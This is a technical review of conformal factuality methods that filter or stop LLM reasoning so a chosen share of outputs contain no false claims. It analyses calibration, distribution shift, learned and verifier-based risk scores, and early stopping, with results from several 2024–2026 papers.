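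In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 nano label claims as true or false and compared its labels with people's. GPT-5 nano also wrote the answers in some of their experiments, so it may have labelled its own false claims as true. Average accuracy is not very reassuring here, because the threshold depends on the most convincing false claims, which are probably the ones a labeller is most likely to miss. The inequality above applies again, with $\delta$ as the share of filtered answers that the labelling model passes and a person would fail.

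### What an average allows

The guarantee holds on average over all questions. Suppose 80% of questions need short solutions and 20% need long ones, and the filter fails on 5% of the short solutions and 30% of the long ones. The overall failure rate is $0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 10\%$, which meets a 90% target. But a user who asks only questions that need long solutions gets a faulty answer 30% of the time.

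If the graph is valid, the filter fails only on answers that contained an error to begin with. When 18.8% of answers contain an error, as in *Differentiable Conformal Training*'s MATH data, the filter can meet a 90% coverage target and still leave an error in about 53% of those answers. Empty outputs also count as successes, so if 30% of outputs are empty and 10% are faulty, one in seven non-empty outputs is faulty.

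No method can guarantee the target for each individual answer without further assumptions about the data, but a guarantee for groups of answers is possible. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, sort answers into groups, such as types of medical question, and set each group's threshold from its own calibration answers. The ranking argument then applies within each group. Their filter judges claims separately, but the same approach works for the subgraph filter's failure points.

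The groups have to be defined by something known before the answer is checked, such as its number of claims, and not by whether it contains an error. Each group also needs at least nine labelled answers for a 90% target. With ten, the group's worst answer sets its threshold, so small groups tend to lose more text.

Separate thresholds are awkward when groups overlap, since an answer can be both long and about geometry. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) addresses this by requiring the target to hold overall and within every group, even when groups overlap. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) replaces the single threshold with one that varies with features of the input, and reports better reliability within subgroups.

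### The luck of the calibration set

The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, although a user normally has only one. If that set happens to contain unusually easy answers, the threshold will be too loose for every future answer.

With independent answers and no ties, the effect has an exact form. The threshold comes from the $k$-th smallest of $n$ calibration scores. The probability that a new score is no larger than this has the same distribution as the $k$-th smallest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, which is $\text{Beta}(k, n+1-k)$. For 50 answers and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k = \lceil 51 \times 0.9 \rceil = 46$, so

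$$\text{coverage given the calibration set} \sim \text{Beta}(46, 5).$$

True coverage has a mean of 0.902 and a standard deviation of about 0.041. The probability that it is below 90% is 43%, below 85% about 11%, and below 80% about 2%. For the subgraph filter, these figures apply if the graph is valid. If the graph is faulty but the labels are direct, coverage is at least this high.

The standard deviation shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled answers. At a 90% target, reducing it to one percentage point takes about 900 labelled answers. For a group with only ten labelled answers, it is about eight points.

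Wang and colleagues' results show this kind of spread. Over 100 random splits of the data, their method's coverage on MATH averaged 90.8% at a 90% target, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from the test sets, which also changed with each split.

A user who wants more certainty can choose a stricter threshold. With 50 answers and $\alpha = 0.1$, the usual rule picks the fifth-smallest failure point. Picking the second-smallest instead gives at least 90% coverage for about 97% of calibration sets, but the filter then deletes more claims.

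### When the model, prompt or questions change

The guarantee assumes that the calibration answers and new answers are exchangeable. Wang and colleagues say that a change of subject, prompt, model or retrieval system could break this assumption. Even a change in settings can break it.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models without changing the questions or retraining the models. They varied only the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, at a 90% target, coverage was 90.2% when the models had the same settings in calibration and use. When the settings differed, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%. In other cases the loss was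 mild, or coverage rose.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested fixed answer options, so their numbers may not carry over to claim filtering, but the problem probably does. Rubin-Toles and colleagues computed risk scores from answers resampled at a temperature of 1. At a lower temperature, resampled answers would be more alike, so a false claim would recur more often and receive a lower risk score than it did during calibration. Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to calibrate for each setting and use the most conservative threshold, which preserves the guarantee for every setting tested.

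Chen and colleagues tested claim filters that judged each claim alone. They filtered answers from small open models after calibrating either on the same model's answers or on 50 of Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 examples. With the GPT-4 examples, coverage could fall below the target, especially at high targets and on MATH. The change of model may not be the only reason, because people had labelled the GPT-4 examples while GPT-5 nano labelled the new answers, and the open models also had reference texts to work from. Some scoring methods met the coverage target with one model, but they kept few true claims and did not meet the target consistently with other models.

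In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and coverage dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers restored coverage but left many more outputs empty.

A change in the mix of questions can have the same effect even if the model doesn't change. In the earlier example, if long solutions rise from 20% to 60% of the total, the failure rate doubles to $0.4 \times 5\% + 0.6 \times 30\% = 20\%$. Separate thresholds for short and long solutions would prevent this, because a 90% guarantee within each group also holds overall, whatever the mix. They would not help if the long solutions became harder. The user would then need to label new answers and recalibrate.

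## Scoring claims so that more of the reasoning survives

The coverage guarantee holds for any risk score, but how much text survives depends heavily on the score, and dependencies make a poor score more costly. Suppose an answer is a chain of seven true steps, and each step's own risk score passes the threshold with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A claim-by-claim filter keeps $7 \times 0.9 = 6.3$ steps on average. A filter that requires every premise keeps step $k$ only if steps 1 to $k$ all pass, so on average it keeps

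$$0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^7 \approx 4.7$$

steps. The last step, which usually contains the answer, survives only 48% of the time.

A better score also helps this filter more. If the pass probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the claim-by-claim filter keeps 12.5% more steps, while the premise-keeping filter keeps 49% more. (Real scores along a chain tend to rise and fall together, and calibration often gives the premise-keeping filter a looser threshold, so the real loss is probably smaller than in this example.)

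### Frequency scores

Rubin-Toles and colleagues took their basic score from Mohri and Hashimoto, who compared each claim with five resampled answers. A claim gets 1 for each answer that supports it, −1 for each that contradicts it and 0 for each that is unrelated. A higher total means a lower risk.

Scoring a claim by checking it against five new answers from the model suits facts such as birth dates, which have one right value. But a mathematics problem often has several valid solutions, and a correct step can be missing from all five answers because the model solved the problem another way. The step then scores 0, and the filter may delete it along with everything that relies on it.

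The scale is also coarse, since five marks can only add up to a whole number from −5 to 5. If a model makes the same mistake every time, the false claim gets the top score. If its premises also get the top score, no threshold can remove the false claim without removing every other claim. With 199 labelled answers and a 95% target, the tenth-smallest failure point sets the threshold, so ten such answers would make the filter delete every claim. Breaking ties, as Mohri and Hashimoto did, makes this less likely.

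### Using the claims that follow

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried descendant weighting, which mixes a claim's own risk with the risks of the claims that rely on it:

$$\rho_{\text{dw}}(c) = (1-\beta)\,\rho(c) + \beta\,\operatorname{median}\{\rho(d) : d \text{ is a descendant of } c\}.$$

They set $\beta = 0.5$. The idea is that a premise deserves more confidence if the model is confident of what follows from it. In the tank example, claim 2 was a true premise with a risk of 0.5, and claim 5 was a false conclusion with a risk of 0.4. Descendant weighting changes the scores as follows (a claim without descendants keeps its own score here):

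| Claim | Own risk | Median risk of descendants | Risk with $\beta = 0.5$ | Risk with $\beta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.395 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.305 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 5 (false) | 0.4 | none | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, claim 2 still looks riskier than claim 5, so the filter can't keep all the true claims without the false one. With $\beta = 0.7$ it can, but only by a small margin. One drawback of the method is that claim 1 now looks riskier, even though nothing about it has changed. Another is that a false premise can look safer if the model is confident in the conclusions it drew from that premise.

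On MATH, the subgraph filter kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% coverage and nearly 90% at 85% coverage. Descendant weighting did best at strict targets, where it always kept at least 40% of the claims. GPT-4 had made errors in 28% of the answers before filtering. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0 to 1 and picked 0.5 because it performed well. They don't mention using separate answers to choose it, which may make the results look slightly better than they should, but they found that small changes in $\beta$ made little difference.

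### Learning the score through the filter

In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng instead learn the score from labelled answers. Their risk score is a constant minus a weighted sum of about 30 features of a claim. These include the claim's frequency score, its position in the answer, its place in the dependency graph, the mathematical topic, and GPT-5 mini's assessment of whether the claim fits with its ancestors.

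Training adjusts the weights in small steps, based on how a small change would affect the number of true claims kept. In the ordinary filter, a small change usually has no effect, but occasionally it abruptly removes a claim and its descendants. Hittesdorf and colleagues therefore train on a smooth approximation of the filter.

They start by replacing the hard threshold with a probability of passing:

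$$p_\tau(c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\tau-\rho(c))/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how gradual the change is. A claim whose risk is 0.1 below the threshold passes with probability 0.73 if $T = 0.1$, and with near certainty if $T = 0.01$.

A claim should survive only if its ancestors do, so the next step combines their probabilities in a weighted geometric mean. If $c$ has $A$ ancestors, each with weight $\gamma$, then

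$$q_\tau(c) = \Big(p_\tau(c)\prod_{a \text{ an ancestor of } c} p_\tau(a)^{\gamma}\Big)^{1/(1+\gamma A)}.$$

If a claim passes with probability 0.9 but its only ancestor passes with probability 0.01, the score is 0.09 for $\gamma = 1$ and 0.02 for $\gamma = 6$. An ordinary average would give 0.46, which is too high because the claim cannot survive without its premise. Multiplying the probabilities would be closer to the real filter, but Hittesdorf and colleagues avoided this because it penalises long chains too heavily. For seven steps at 0.9, the product is 0.48, while the geometric mean is 0.9.

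The imitation then has to find each answer's failure point. For every candidate threshold, it computes a violation score $V_\tau$, which is near 0 if the filter would remove all the false claims and near 1 if one would probably get through. The smooth failure point is a weighted average of all the candidate thresholds, known as a soft maximum:

$$\tilde f = \sum_\tau w_\tau\,\tau, \qquad w_\tau \propto e^{\,b(\lambda\tau - V_\tau)}.$$

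High thresholds get more weight unless they let false claims through. The constant $\lambda$ balances threshold height against false claims, and a larger $b$ concentrates the weight on the best threshold.

In each round of training, Hittesdorf and colleagues split the training answers into two groups. They compute smooth failure points for one group and take a smooth quantile of them as the threshold. They apply this threshold to the other group and adjust the weights to maximise the average number of true claims kept,

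$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ \sum_{c \text{ true in answer } i} q_i(c),$$

where $M$ is the number of answers in that group and $q_i(c)$ is the probability that claim $c$ survives. Because the threshold is part of the calculation, a change that makes a false claim look safer also counts against the score by making the threshold stricter for everyone.

After training, they discard the imitation and put the learned score into the original discrete filter. Errors in the imitation can therefore reduce how much text the filter keeps but not its coverage, provided the final calibration uses answers not used in training. They prove that the imitation converges to the discrete filter if the temperatures shrink in the right order. At practical temperatures, the two agreed on 90% to 100% of decisions about individual claims, depending on $\alpha$.

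### How many more claims survive

Hittesdorf and colleagues tested the learned score on their 202 MATH and 710 FELM problems, whose answers average 7.3 and 4.0 claims. They repeated each experiment on 20 splits of the data, with 70% for training, 15% for deciding when to stop training and 15% for testing. Their main baseline was the same filter with frequency scores and descendant weighting. They also tried single features as the score, and the best of these on MATH was reachability, which measures how well connected a claim is in the dependency graph. The MATH results were:

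| Target coverage (%) | Coverage with learned score (%) | Claims kept, learned score | Claims kept, frequency | Claims kept, reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 96.55 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 1.60 |
| 96 | 95.59 | 2.22 | 1.14 | 2.04 |
| 95 | 95.55 | 2.31 | 1.44 | 2.16 |
| 94 | 94.14 | 3.56 | 1.74 | 2.87 |
| 93 | 93.14 | 3.63 | 2.01 | 2.69 |
| 92 | 94.14 | 3.69 | 2.31 | 3.26 |
| 91 | 90.64 | 5.57 | 2.75 | 3.72 |
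| 90 | 89.64 | 5.99 | 3.33 | 4.18 |

At a 90% target, the learned score kept 82% of the claims and the frequency score kept 46%. At 97%, the learned score kept more than twice as many claims as the frequency score, but still only about a quarter of the answer. Coverage missed the target at four of the eight levels, always by less than half a percentage point, which chance could easily explain with 202 problems.

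The gains on FELM were smaller. The learned score kept 71% of the claims at a 90% target, against 69% for the frequency score, and 18% against 11% at a 99% target. At a 92% target it kept less, 53% against 61%, but its coverage was 93.6%, so it was filtering more strictly than necessary. Hittesdorf and colleagues suggest that frequency is more reliable on FELM because the chains of reasoning are shorter.

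An ordinary classifier (XGBoost), trained on the same features to tell true claims from false ones, did not work as a substitute for the learned score. With it, the filter kept almost no claims at strict targets. A classifier is trained to be accurate across claims in general, while the threshold depends on the few false claims that receive the most confidence. At the 91% target, the learned score gave false claims slightly more confidence than true ones on average, yet the filter still kept twice as many claims with it as with the frequency score.

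### What the learned score relies on

In one MATH answer, all 12 claims were correct. The solution used Vieta's formulas, which relate the coefficients of a polynomial to the sum and product of its roots. GPT-5 mini rarely used this method when it answered the question again, so key steps had a frequency score of 0. At a 94% target, the baseline kept none of the 12 claims, while the learned score kept nine. One of those nine had a frequency score of 0 but scored well overall because of its connections in the graph and its late position in the answer.

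Another answer contained the false claim "The integer represented by the input is greater than 0", which all five new answers supported. The baseline kept all seven of the answer's claims, while the learned score rejected them all, partly because the false claim had no ancestors. On MATH, the learned score gives frequency so little weight that perfect support adds only 0.11 to a claim's score. Graph connections added 0.82 to the claim in the Vieta example.

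Reachability does not depend on a claim's content, yet using it alone kept 1.60 claims at the 97% target, nearly as many as the full learned score (last column of the table). At strict targets, most of the improvement over frequency therefore seems to come from the shape of the graph. The shape may help because GPT-5 mini's bad answers tend to have untidy graphs. Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that the score may not carry over to reasoning that is well structured but wrong, and a stronger model may well make mistakes of that kind.

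### How reliable the gains are

Hittesdorf and colleagues tried many combinations of settings, including $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and the temperatures, and chose the settings separately for each target. They do not say which data they used to choose them. If they used the test answers, both retention and coverage would look better than they would on new questions. The chosen settings are rather erratic, which suggests that some of them fit noise. On MATH, for example, $\gamma$ goes from 6 to 1.5 and back to 6 as the target moves from 94% to 92%. They also tuned the baseline's $\beta$ separately for each target, so the baseline had the same advantage, but it had only one setting to tune.

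On FELM, they also changed the number of features, using seven for targets of 92% and above and 20 for targets of 91% and 90%. They selected features by correlation with the true labels, again without saying which answers they used. The share of claims kept jumps from 53% to 69% between the 92% and 91% targets, where the features change.

It is also unclear which answers set the final threshold. The 15% of MATH answers reserved for deciding when to stop training come to about 30, but a 97% target requires at least 33. If the training answers helped set the threshold, the learned score would probably look better on them than on new answers, and the formal guarantee would no longer apply exactly.

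There is also little training data, since only 38 of the 202 MATH answers contained an error and each training set had about 27 faulty answers from which to learn 30 weights. The baseline is uncertain too. In a separate comparison of single features in the same paper, the frequency score kept 2.21 claims at the 90% target instead of 3.33. That comparison used a slightly different $\beta$ and had coverage of 92% instead of 89.7%.

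The learned score probably helps on MATH, since it kept at least 60% more claims than the main baseline at every target in the table. But the gain could easily be smaller in a test with settings fixed in advance.

### A verifier's scores on 12,500 problems

Bao and colleagues tested the subgraph filter on far more data, with a simpler score. Qwen-Flash, a small commercial model from Alibaba, wrote solutions to 12,500 MATH problems, split them into claims and drew the dependency graphs. As a verifier, it then read the problem, claims and graph and gave each claim a confidence between 0 and 1. The prompt reserved very high scores for claims that were clearly correct. Finally, Qwen-Flash labelled each claim as acceptable or not, with access to the official solution. By these labels, 81.3% of the solutions had no errors.

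They compared the ordinary rule, which requires the same confidence from every set of claims, with three variants. One adjusts the required confidence to the problem's difficulty, using the difficulty levels that come with MATH. The other two also relax the requirement for sets that contain more of the answer. For a set $S$ from an answer with $N$ claims, the linear version adds

$$\mu(S) = \bar\mu_d - |\bar\mu_d|\left(\frac{|S|}{N} - \frac12\right)$$

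to the requirement, where $\bar\mu_d$ is the average failure level for faulty answers of difficulty $d$. The other version uses square roots of the shares instead. All of them return the largest ancestor-closed set that meets the requirement, so the length-adjusted versions can return sets that never appear on the subgraph filter's list of candidates.

Each experiment used 10,000 problems for calibration and 2,500 for testing, with 100 random splits. The results, in percent, were:

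| Rule | Claims kept, 90% target | Final claim kept, 90% target | Claims kept, 95% target | Final claim kept, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subgraph filter | 82.9 | 67.9 | 56.2 | 37.0 |
| Adjusted for difficulty | 83.0 | 68.0 | 66.1 | 47.3 |
| Also adjusted for length, linear | 87.9 | 87.7 | 62.1 | 78.4 |
| Also adjusted for length, square root | 87.5 | 84.0 | 64.1 | 75.2 |

The length adjustments have their largest effect on the final claim. At a 95% target, the linear version kept that claim in more than twice as many answers as the ordinary filter did, which matters to a user who mainly wants the result.

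Part of the gain at 95% may come from breaking ties. With 10,000 calibration answers and no ties, coverage should be almost exactly 95%, but the ordinary filter covered 96.4%. The verifier probably gave many claims identical scores, and the filter has to remove every set whose score equals the threshold. The adjusted versions spread these scores out, and their coverage was within 0.1 points of the target.

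The adjusted versions use the calibration answers both to estimate $\bar\mu_d$ and to set the threshold, so the exact guarantee doesn't apply. This reuse made little practical difference because there were so many answers and so few quantities to estimate. The lack of difficulty labels on real questions is a bigger obstacle.

Bao and colleagues also tried calibrating for a stronger condition, which requires the verifier's scores to be accurate for every ancestor-closed set, including the correct ones. With this condition, the filter returned empty answers almost every time. They prove that the condition raises the threshold by at least 1 on their scale, which is equivalent to requiring 0.5 more confidence in every claim. If the ordinary filter already requires a confidence above 0.5, no claim can meet the new threshold.

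### Why the same filter keeps such different amounts

The three MATH experiments give very different pictures of the subgraph filter at 90% coverage:

| Experiment | Model that wrote the answers | Answers with an error | Score | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin-Toles and colleagues | GPT-4 | 28% | Frequency | About 80% |
| Hittesdorf and colleagues, baseline | GPT-5 mini | 18.8% | Frequency | 46% |
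| Bao and colleagues | Qwen-Flash | 18.7% | Verifier's confidence | 83% |

The base error rate, the share of unfiltered answers that contain an error, does not explain the difference. With a 90% target, the filter is allowed to fail on 53% of the faulty answers in Hittesdorf and colleagues' data, but on only $0.1/0.28$, or 36%, of those in Rubin-Toles and colleagues' data. Hittesdorf and colleagues' baseline therefore had an easier task, yet it kept a far smaller share of claims. Bao and colleagues had almost the same base error rate as Hittesdorf and colleagues, but their filter kept nearly twice as large a share.

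Answer length doesn't explain it either. The answers in Bao and colleagues' experiment averaged about 12 claims, which should have made it harder to keep whole chains.

The score is a more likely cause. A verifier can recognise an unusual but valid step that a frequency score would rate low. Frequency may also work less well for GPT-5 mini than for GPT-4, if the mistakes a stronger model still makes are consistent. The false claim with perfect support fits this explanation, but one example is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues, who studied filters that judge claims separately, also conclude that how well filtering works depends critically on the score.

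The labels may also account for some of the difference. People checked the labels for the two frequency experiments, but Qwen-Flash both scored and labelled the claims in the third. If it misses the same mistakes when scoring and labelling, those mistakes count as correct, and the filter appears to keep more text at a given coverage. Bao and colleagues say that their guarantee concerns the judge's labels, not objective correctness. Running both scores on the same answers, with human labels, would show how much of the difference is due to the score.

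Results can be much worse on other kinds of questions. When Wang and colleagues ran the subgraph filter on a question-answering dataset, it kept 17% of the claims on average and often kept none.

### When most answers are already correct

In Hittesdorf and colleagues' MATH data, 81.2% of the answers had no errors, so filtering matters only for target error rates below about 19%, and most of the answers that the filter shortens were already correct. Raising coverage from 81% to 90% required removing 54% of the claims with the frequency score and 18% with the learned score.

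Stronger models make this trade-off harder. Suppose a model makes errors in only 2% of its answers. A filter is then pointless for any target up to 98%. Catching half of the faulty answers means setting a 99% target, which requires at least 99 labelled answers. On average, only two of those would contain an error, and the worst one would set the threshold. With 999 labelled answers, about 20 would be faulty and the tenth-smallest failure point would set the threshold, making it much more stable. But people would have to check all 999 answers to find those 20, and training a learned score would require more faulty answers still.

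A user who can recognise hard questions in advance can reduce this drawback by calibrating only on hard questions, where the model makes more mistakes, and filtering only the answers to such questions.

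## Stopping the reasoning early instead of cutting it afterwards

Filtering a finished answer can't prevent a mistake at step 3 from affecting everything the model writes afterwards. Wang and colleagues (ICML 2026) instead apply the threshold while the model is still writing. After each new claim, they score the whole answer so far. The first time the score exceeds the threshold, the model stops, and the user gets everything before the latest claim.

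### A score for a partial answer

Wang and colleagues train a small neural network to estimate whether a partial answer is free of false claims. Its inputs are the mean, spread, minimum and maximum of the claims' frequency scores, plus a few numbers that describe the shape of the dependency graph. They train it on 30% of the labelled answers and use 35% for calibration and 35% for testing.

Write $U$ for a partial answer, $|U|$ for its number of claims and $B(U)$ for its estimated risk, which lies between 0 and 1. The score is

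$$S(U) = B(U) + \lambda\,|U|.$$

The second term adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for every claim. Without it, the score could fall as the answer grows.

### Why the score must not fall

Take the tank answer again, with its four true claims followed by a false one, and suppose the estimated risks are as follows:

| Claims so far | Estimated risk | Highest estimated risk so far | Score with $\lambda = 0.1$ |
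|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1–2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 1–3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 1–4 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 1–5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 |

Suppose the aim is to keep all four true claims. Without the penalty, their estimated risk is 0.30, so calibration would treat a threshold of 0.30 as loose enough. But with that threshold the model stops at claim 2, where the risk is 0.35, and the user gets only claim 1. With the penalty, the score never falls as claims are added, so a threshold that admits the first four claims also admits every shorter version.

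The penalty has to outweigh the largest drop in estimated risk per added claim. Wang and colleagues define this as

$$\kappa = \sup \frac{\max\{B(U)-B(U'),\,0\}}{|U'|-|U|},$$

taken over all questions and all pairs of ancestor-closed sets in which $U'$ extends $U$. Then

$$S(U')-S(U) = \lambda(|U'|-|U|) - (B(U)-B(U')) \ge (\lambda-\kappa)(|U'|-|U|),$$

which is never negative if $\lambda \ge \kappa$. In the table, the largest drop is 0.10 for one claim, so $\lambda = 0.1$ is just enough.

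Nobody can compute $\kappa$ over all possible questions, so Wang and colleagues measure the drops in their calibration answers and initially set $\lambda$ to a high quantile of those drops. On MATH, the violations disappeared once $\lambda$ exceeded the measured drops, but a new answer can always contain a larger one. The exact guarantee also requires the score to be fixed before calibration, and it isn't if $\lambda$ is chosen from the calibration answers. Measuring the drops on the training answers instead would meet this requirement.

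Setting $\lambda = 1$ is always safe, because the estimated risk can't drop by more than 1, but the score then depends mostly on the number of claims. A threshold of 3.4, for example, would always admit two claims and never admit four, regardless of their content. Smaller penalties cause a milder version of the same problem, since a long enough answer reaches any threshold even if every claim in it is true.

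A simpler remedy is to use the highest estimated risk so far, as in the third column. This maximum can't fall, so it needs no penalty. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind. It scores each step separately and keeps the steps before the first score above the threshold.

The penalty is also unnecessary if the aim is only to keep false claims out. Claim 5 gets in only if the model passes the check at claim 5 itself, where the estimated risk is 0.60. An earlier peak can make the model stop too soon, but it can't let the false claim through. Wang and colleagues need the condition in their proof because they describe the output as the last partial answer under the threshold, which can differ from the last one before the estimated risk first crosses the threshold.

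Conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from coverage to other kinds of loss, similarly requires that a looser threshold never reduce the loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that without this condition the risk can exceed the target by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log m / n}$, for $m$ candidate thresholds and $n$ calibration examples. With 100 thresholds, that expression is 0.30 for 50 examples and 0.02 for 10,000. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) instead uses Learn Then Test, a calibration method that doesn't need the condition.

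### No false claim kept, or no true claim missed

Wang and colleagues offer two targets. Let $T$ be the set of true claims in the answer the model would have written without stopping, and let $\hat U$ be the output. The no-false target is

$$P(\hat U \subseteq T) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

and the no-miss target is

$$P(T \subseteq \hat U) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The no-false target is the usual one and requires excluding every false claim. The no-miss target allows false claims as long as no true claim is lost. Wang and colleagues introduced the no-miss target because filters that exclude every false claim often return nothing. For the tank answer, stopping after claim 4 meets both targets. If a false claim came between two true ones, no stopping point could meet both.

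For the no-false target, calibration uses only the $m$ answers that contain a false claim. It records the score at which the first false claim enters each answer and takes the $\lfloor \alpha(m+1) \rfloor$-th smallest as the threshold. The paper's proof has "largest", but this must be a slip, because it would admit most of the errors. For the no-miss target, calibration records the score at which the last true claim enters and uses the $1-\alpha$ quantile of these scores. The tank answer would contribute 1.10 to the no-false scores and 0.70 to the no-miss scores.

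The no-false calibration leaves out error-free answers, which makes it much stricter than the subgraph filter's calibration. It limits failures to 10% of the answers that contain an error, while the subgraph filter limits them to 10% of all answers. If a fifth of answers contain an error, the stopping rule would fail on about 2% of all answers.

### How much text remains

Wang and colleagues tested both targets on MATH, GSM8K and a set of general-knowledge questions (QA), with 100 random splits of each. The results, in percent, were:

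| Dataset | Target | No-false: coverage | No-false: claims kept | No-miss: coverage | No-miss: claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 90 | 90.8 | 34.8 | 89.4 | 6.6 |
| MATH | 95 | 94.3 | 21.7 | 94.7 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K | 90 | 92.1 | 26.9 | 90.2 | 4.1 |
| GSM8K | 95 | 95.3 | 18.1 | 94.5 | 2.2 |
| QA | 90 | 89.9 | 25.3 | 90.0 | 10.3 |
| QA | 95 | 94.8 | 13.9 | 95.7 | 6.3 |

Coverage is close to the target throughout, but the no-false rule keeps only a quarter to a third of the claims at the 90% target. The choice of test answers may be part of the reason. Most of them probably contained a false claim, since coverage should have been well above 90% if many had been error-free. An answer whose third claim is false can keep at most two claims under the no-false rule, however good the score is. The retention figures are therefore not comparable with the subgraph filter's 80% on MATH, which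 included many error-free answers.

The no-miss rule, by contrast, removes very little at a 90% target and leaves about half a false claim per answer on average. False claims make up 9% of the remaining text on MATH, 12% on GSM8K and 25% on QA. That might be acceptable for a draft that someone else will check, but not for an answer a reader has to rely on.

The learned score is only sometimes better than a simple one. Wang and colleagues also tried basing the score on the highest risk of any single claim. For the no-false target on MATH at 90%, this kept 35.7% of the claims with 94.2% coverage, slightly better than the learned score on both counts. The learned score kept slightly more claims on GSM8K (26.9% against 25.1%) and clearly more on QA (25.3% against 18.4%).

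### When later steps do not depend on the mistake

Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with a GSM8K problem about electricity. Ada uses 12 units a day at $1.50 each and adds a device that uses 2 more, and the question is how much her weekly bill rises. At step 2, Llama 3.1 8B treated the daily figure as hourly and multiplied it by 24, and its final answer was $1,512 instead of $21. Step 4, which adds 12 and 2 to get 14, is correct and doesn't use step 2. A rule that stops at the mistake keeps only step 1, but a filter that works on the finished answer can keep steps 1 and 4.

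How much stopping early loses depends on how much the reasoning branches. Wang and colleagues found that 45 of the 50 GSM8K solutions they examined were straight chains, in which each step relies on the one before. A premise-keeping filter would remove everything after a mistake in such a chain anyway. MATH solutions seem to branch more, judging by how poorly the straight-chain graph did there, so stopping probably loses more. The loss could be larger still in the long traces of reasoning models, because a model stopped during a failed attempt never writes the one that works.

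Stopping early can lose little text if errors are rare and the score is good. Cheung and colleagues apply their rule to finished traces, but like early stopping, it keeps an unbroken run of steps from the start. At a 95% target, it kept 97% of the steps on arithmetic problems and 82% on GSM8K. Their scores came from a model trained to judge individual reasoning steps, not from resampling. Their test was also easier, because most of the solutions contained no errors. Accepting or rejecting each solution as a whole would have kept almost as much, 96% and 78%.

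Wang and colleagues' method also saves some computation. In their test of final answers, with two of the three models it used about 8% fewer tokens than filtering afterwards, and with the third it used less than 1% fewer. Other stopping rules are designed mainly to save computation. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) stops a model when its current answer is probably right, or when the question is probably too hard for the model. It controls how often the final answer is wrong but gives no guarantee about the steps, so a right answer can come with false reasoning.

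### Rewriting the doubtful step

To test whether their method improves final answers, Wang and colleagues had the model rewrite its latest step at the threshold instead of stopping. The model kept the earlier steps fixed and then continued. They used an 80% target and compared the results with the model's original answers and with those from the subgraph filter. The original answers already included some rethinking at random points, so the comparison with them partly tests whether it is better to rethink at risky points.

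The paper gives percentages, from which one can work out the counts:

| Dataset and model | Questions | Right originally | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after rewriting | Right after subgraph filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 500 | 257 | 105 | 42 | 320 | 106 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 4B | 50 | 23 | 10 | 4 | 29 | 23 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 50 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 28 | 10 |
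| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 26 | 5 | 1 | 30 | 8 |
| MATH, Qwen3 4B | 50 | 9 | 18 | 2 | 25 | 7 |
| MATH, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 50 | 38 | 2 | 1 | 39 | 20 |

Rewriting helped in five of the six cases. The gains for Llama on GSM8K and Qwen on MATH are too large to attribute to chance, but the other changes are small for samples of 50.

Wang and colleagues advertise an average accuracy improvement of 18.77%, but accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points on average. The 18.77 figure is the share of wrong answers corrected minus the share of right answers spoiled, averaged over the six cases. It measures the gain over the original answers, not the margin over the subgraph filter, whose mean on the same measure was −46.3. Because the two shares have different denominators, the difference between them can be positive even when accuracy falls. DeepSeek scored +13.4 on GSM8K while its number of right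 answers fell from 33 to 28.

The subgraph filter's poor results are weak evidence about its value as a filter. It was designed to delete doubtful claims, and an answer probably counts as wrong in this evaluation if its conclusion has been deleted.

The original answers are also an unreliable baseline. DeepSeek was the smallest of the three models but had the most right answers on MATH and the highest share of right answers on GSM8K. The required output format may have lowered the larger models' scores. In a second test on 50 GSM8K questions with a plainer prompt, DeepSeek again finished with 28 right answers, but this time it started with only 15. Wang and colleagues also describe the reference answers as coming from "randomized rethinking", so it is unclear whether "right" means matching the benchmark's own answers.

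They recommend the no-miss target when an early error would otherwise cut the answer very short. In a test on 59 such questions, the no-miss target gave 31 right answers and the no-false target gave 30.

### Whether the guarantee survives rewriting

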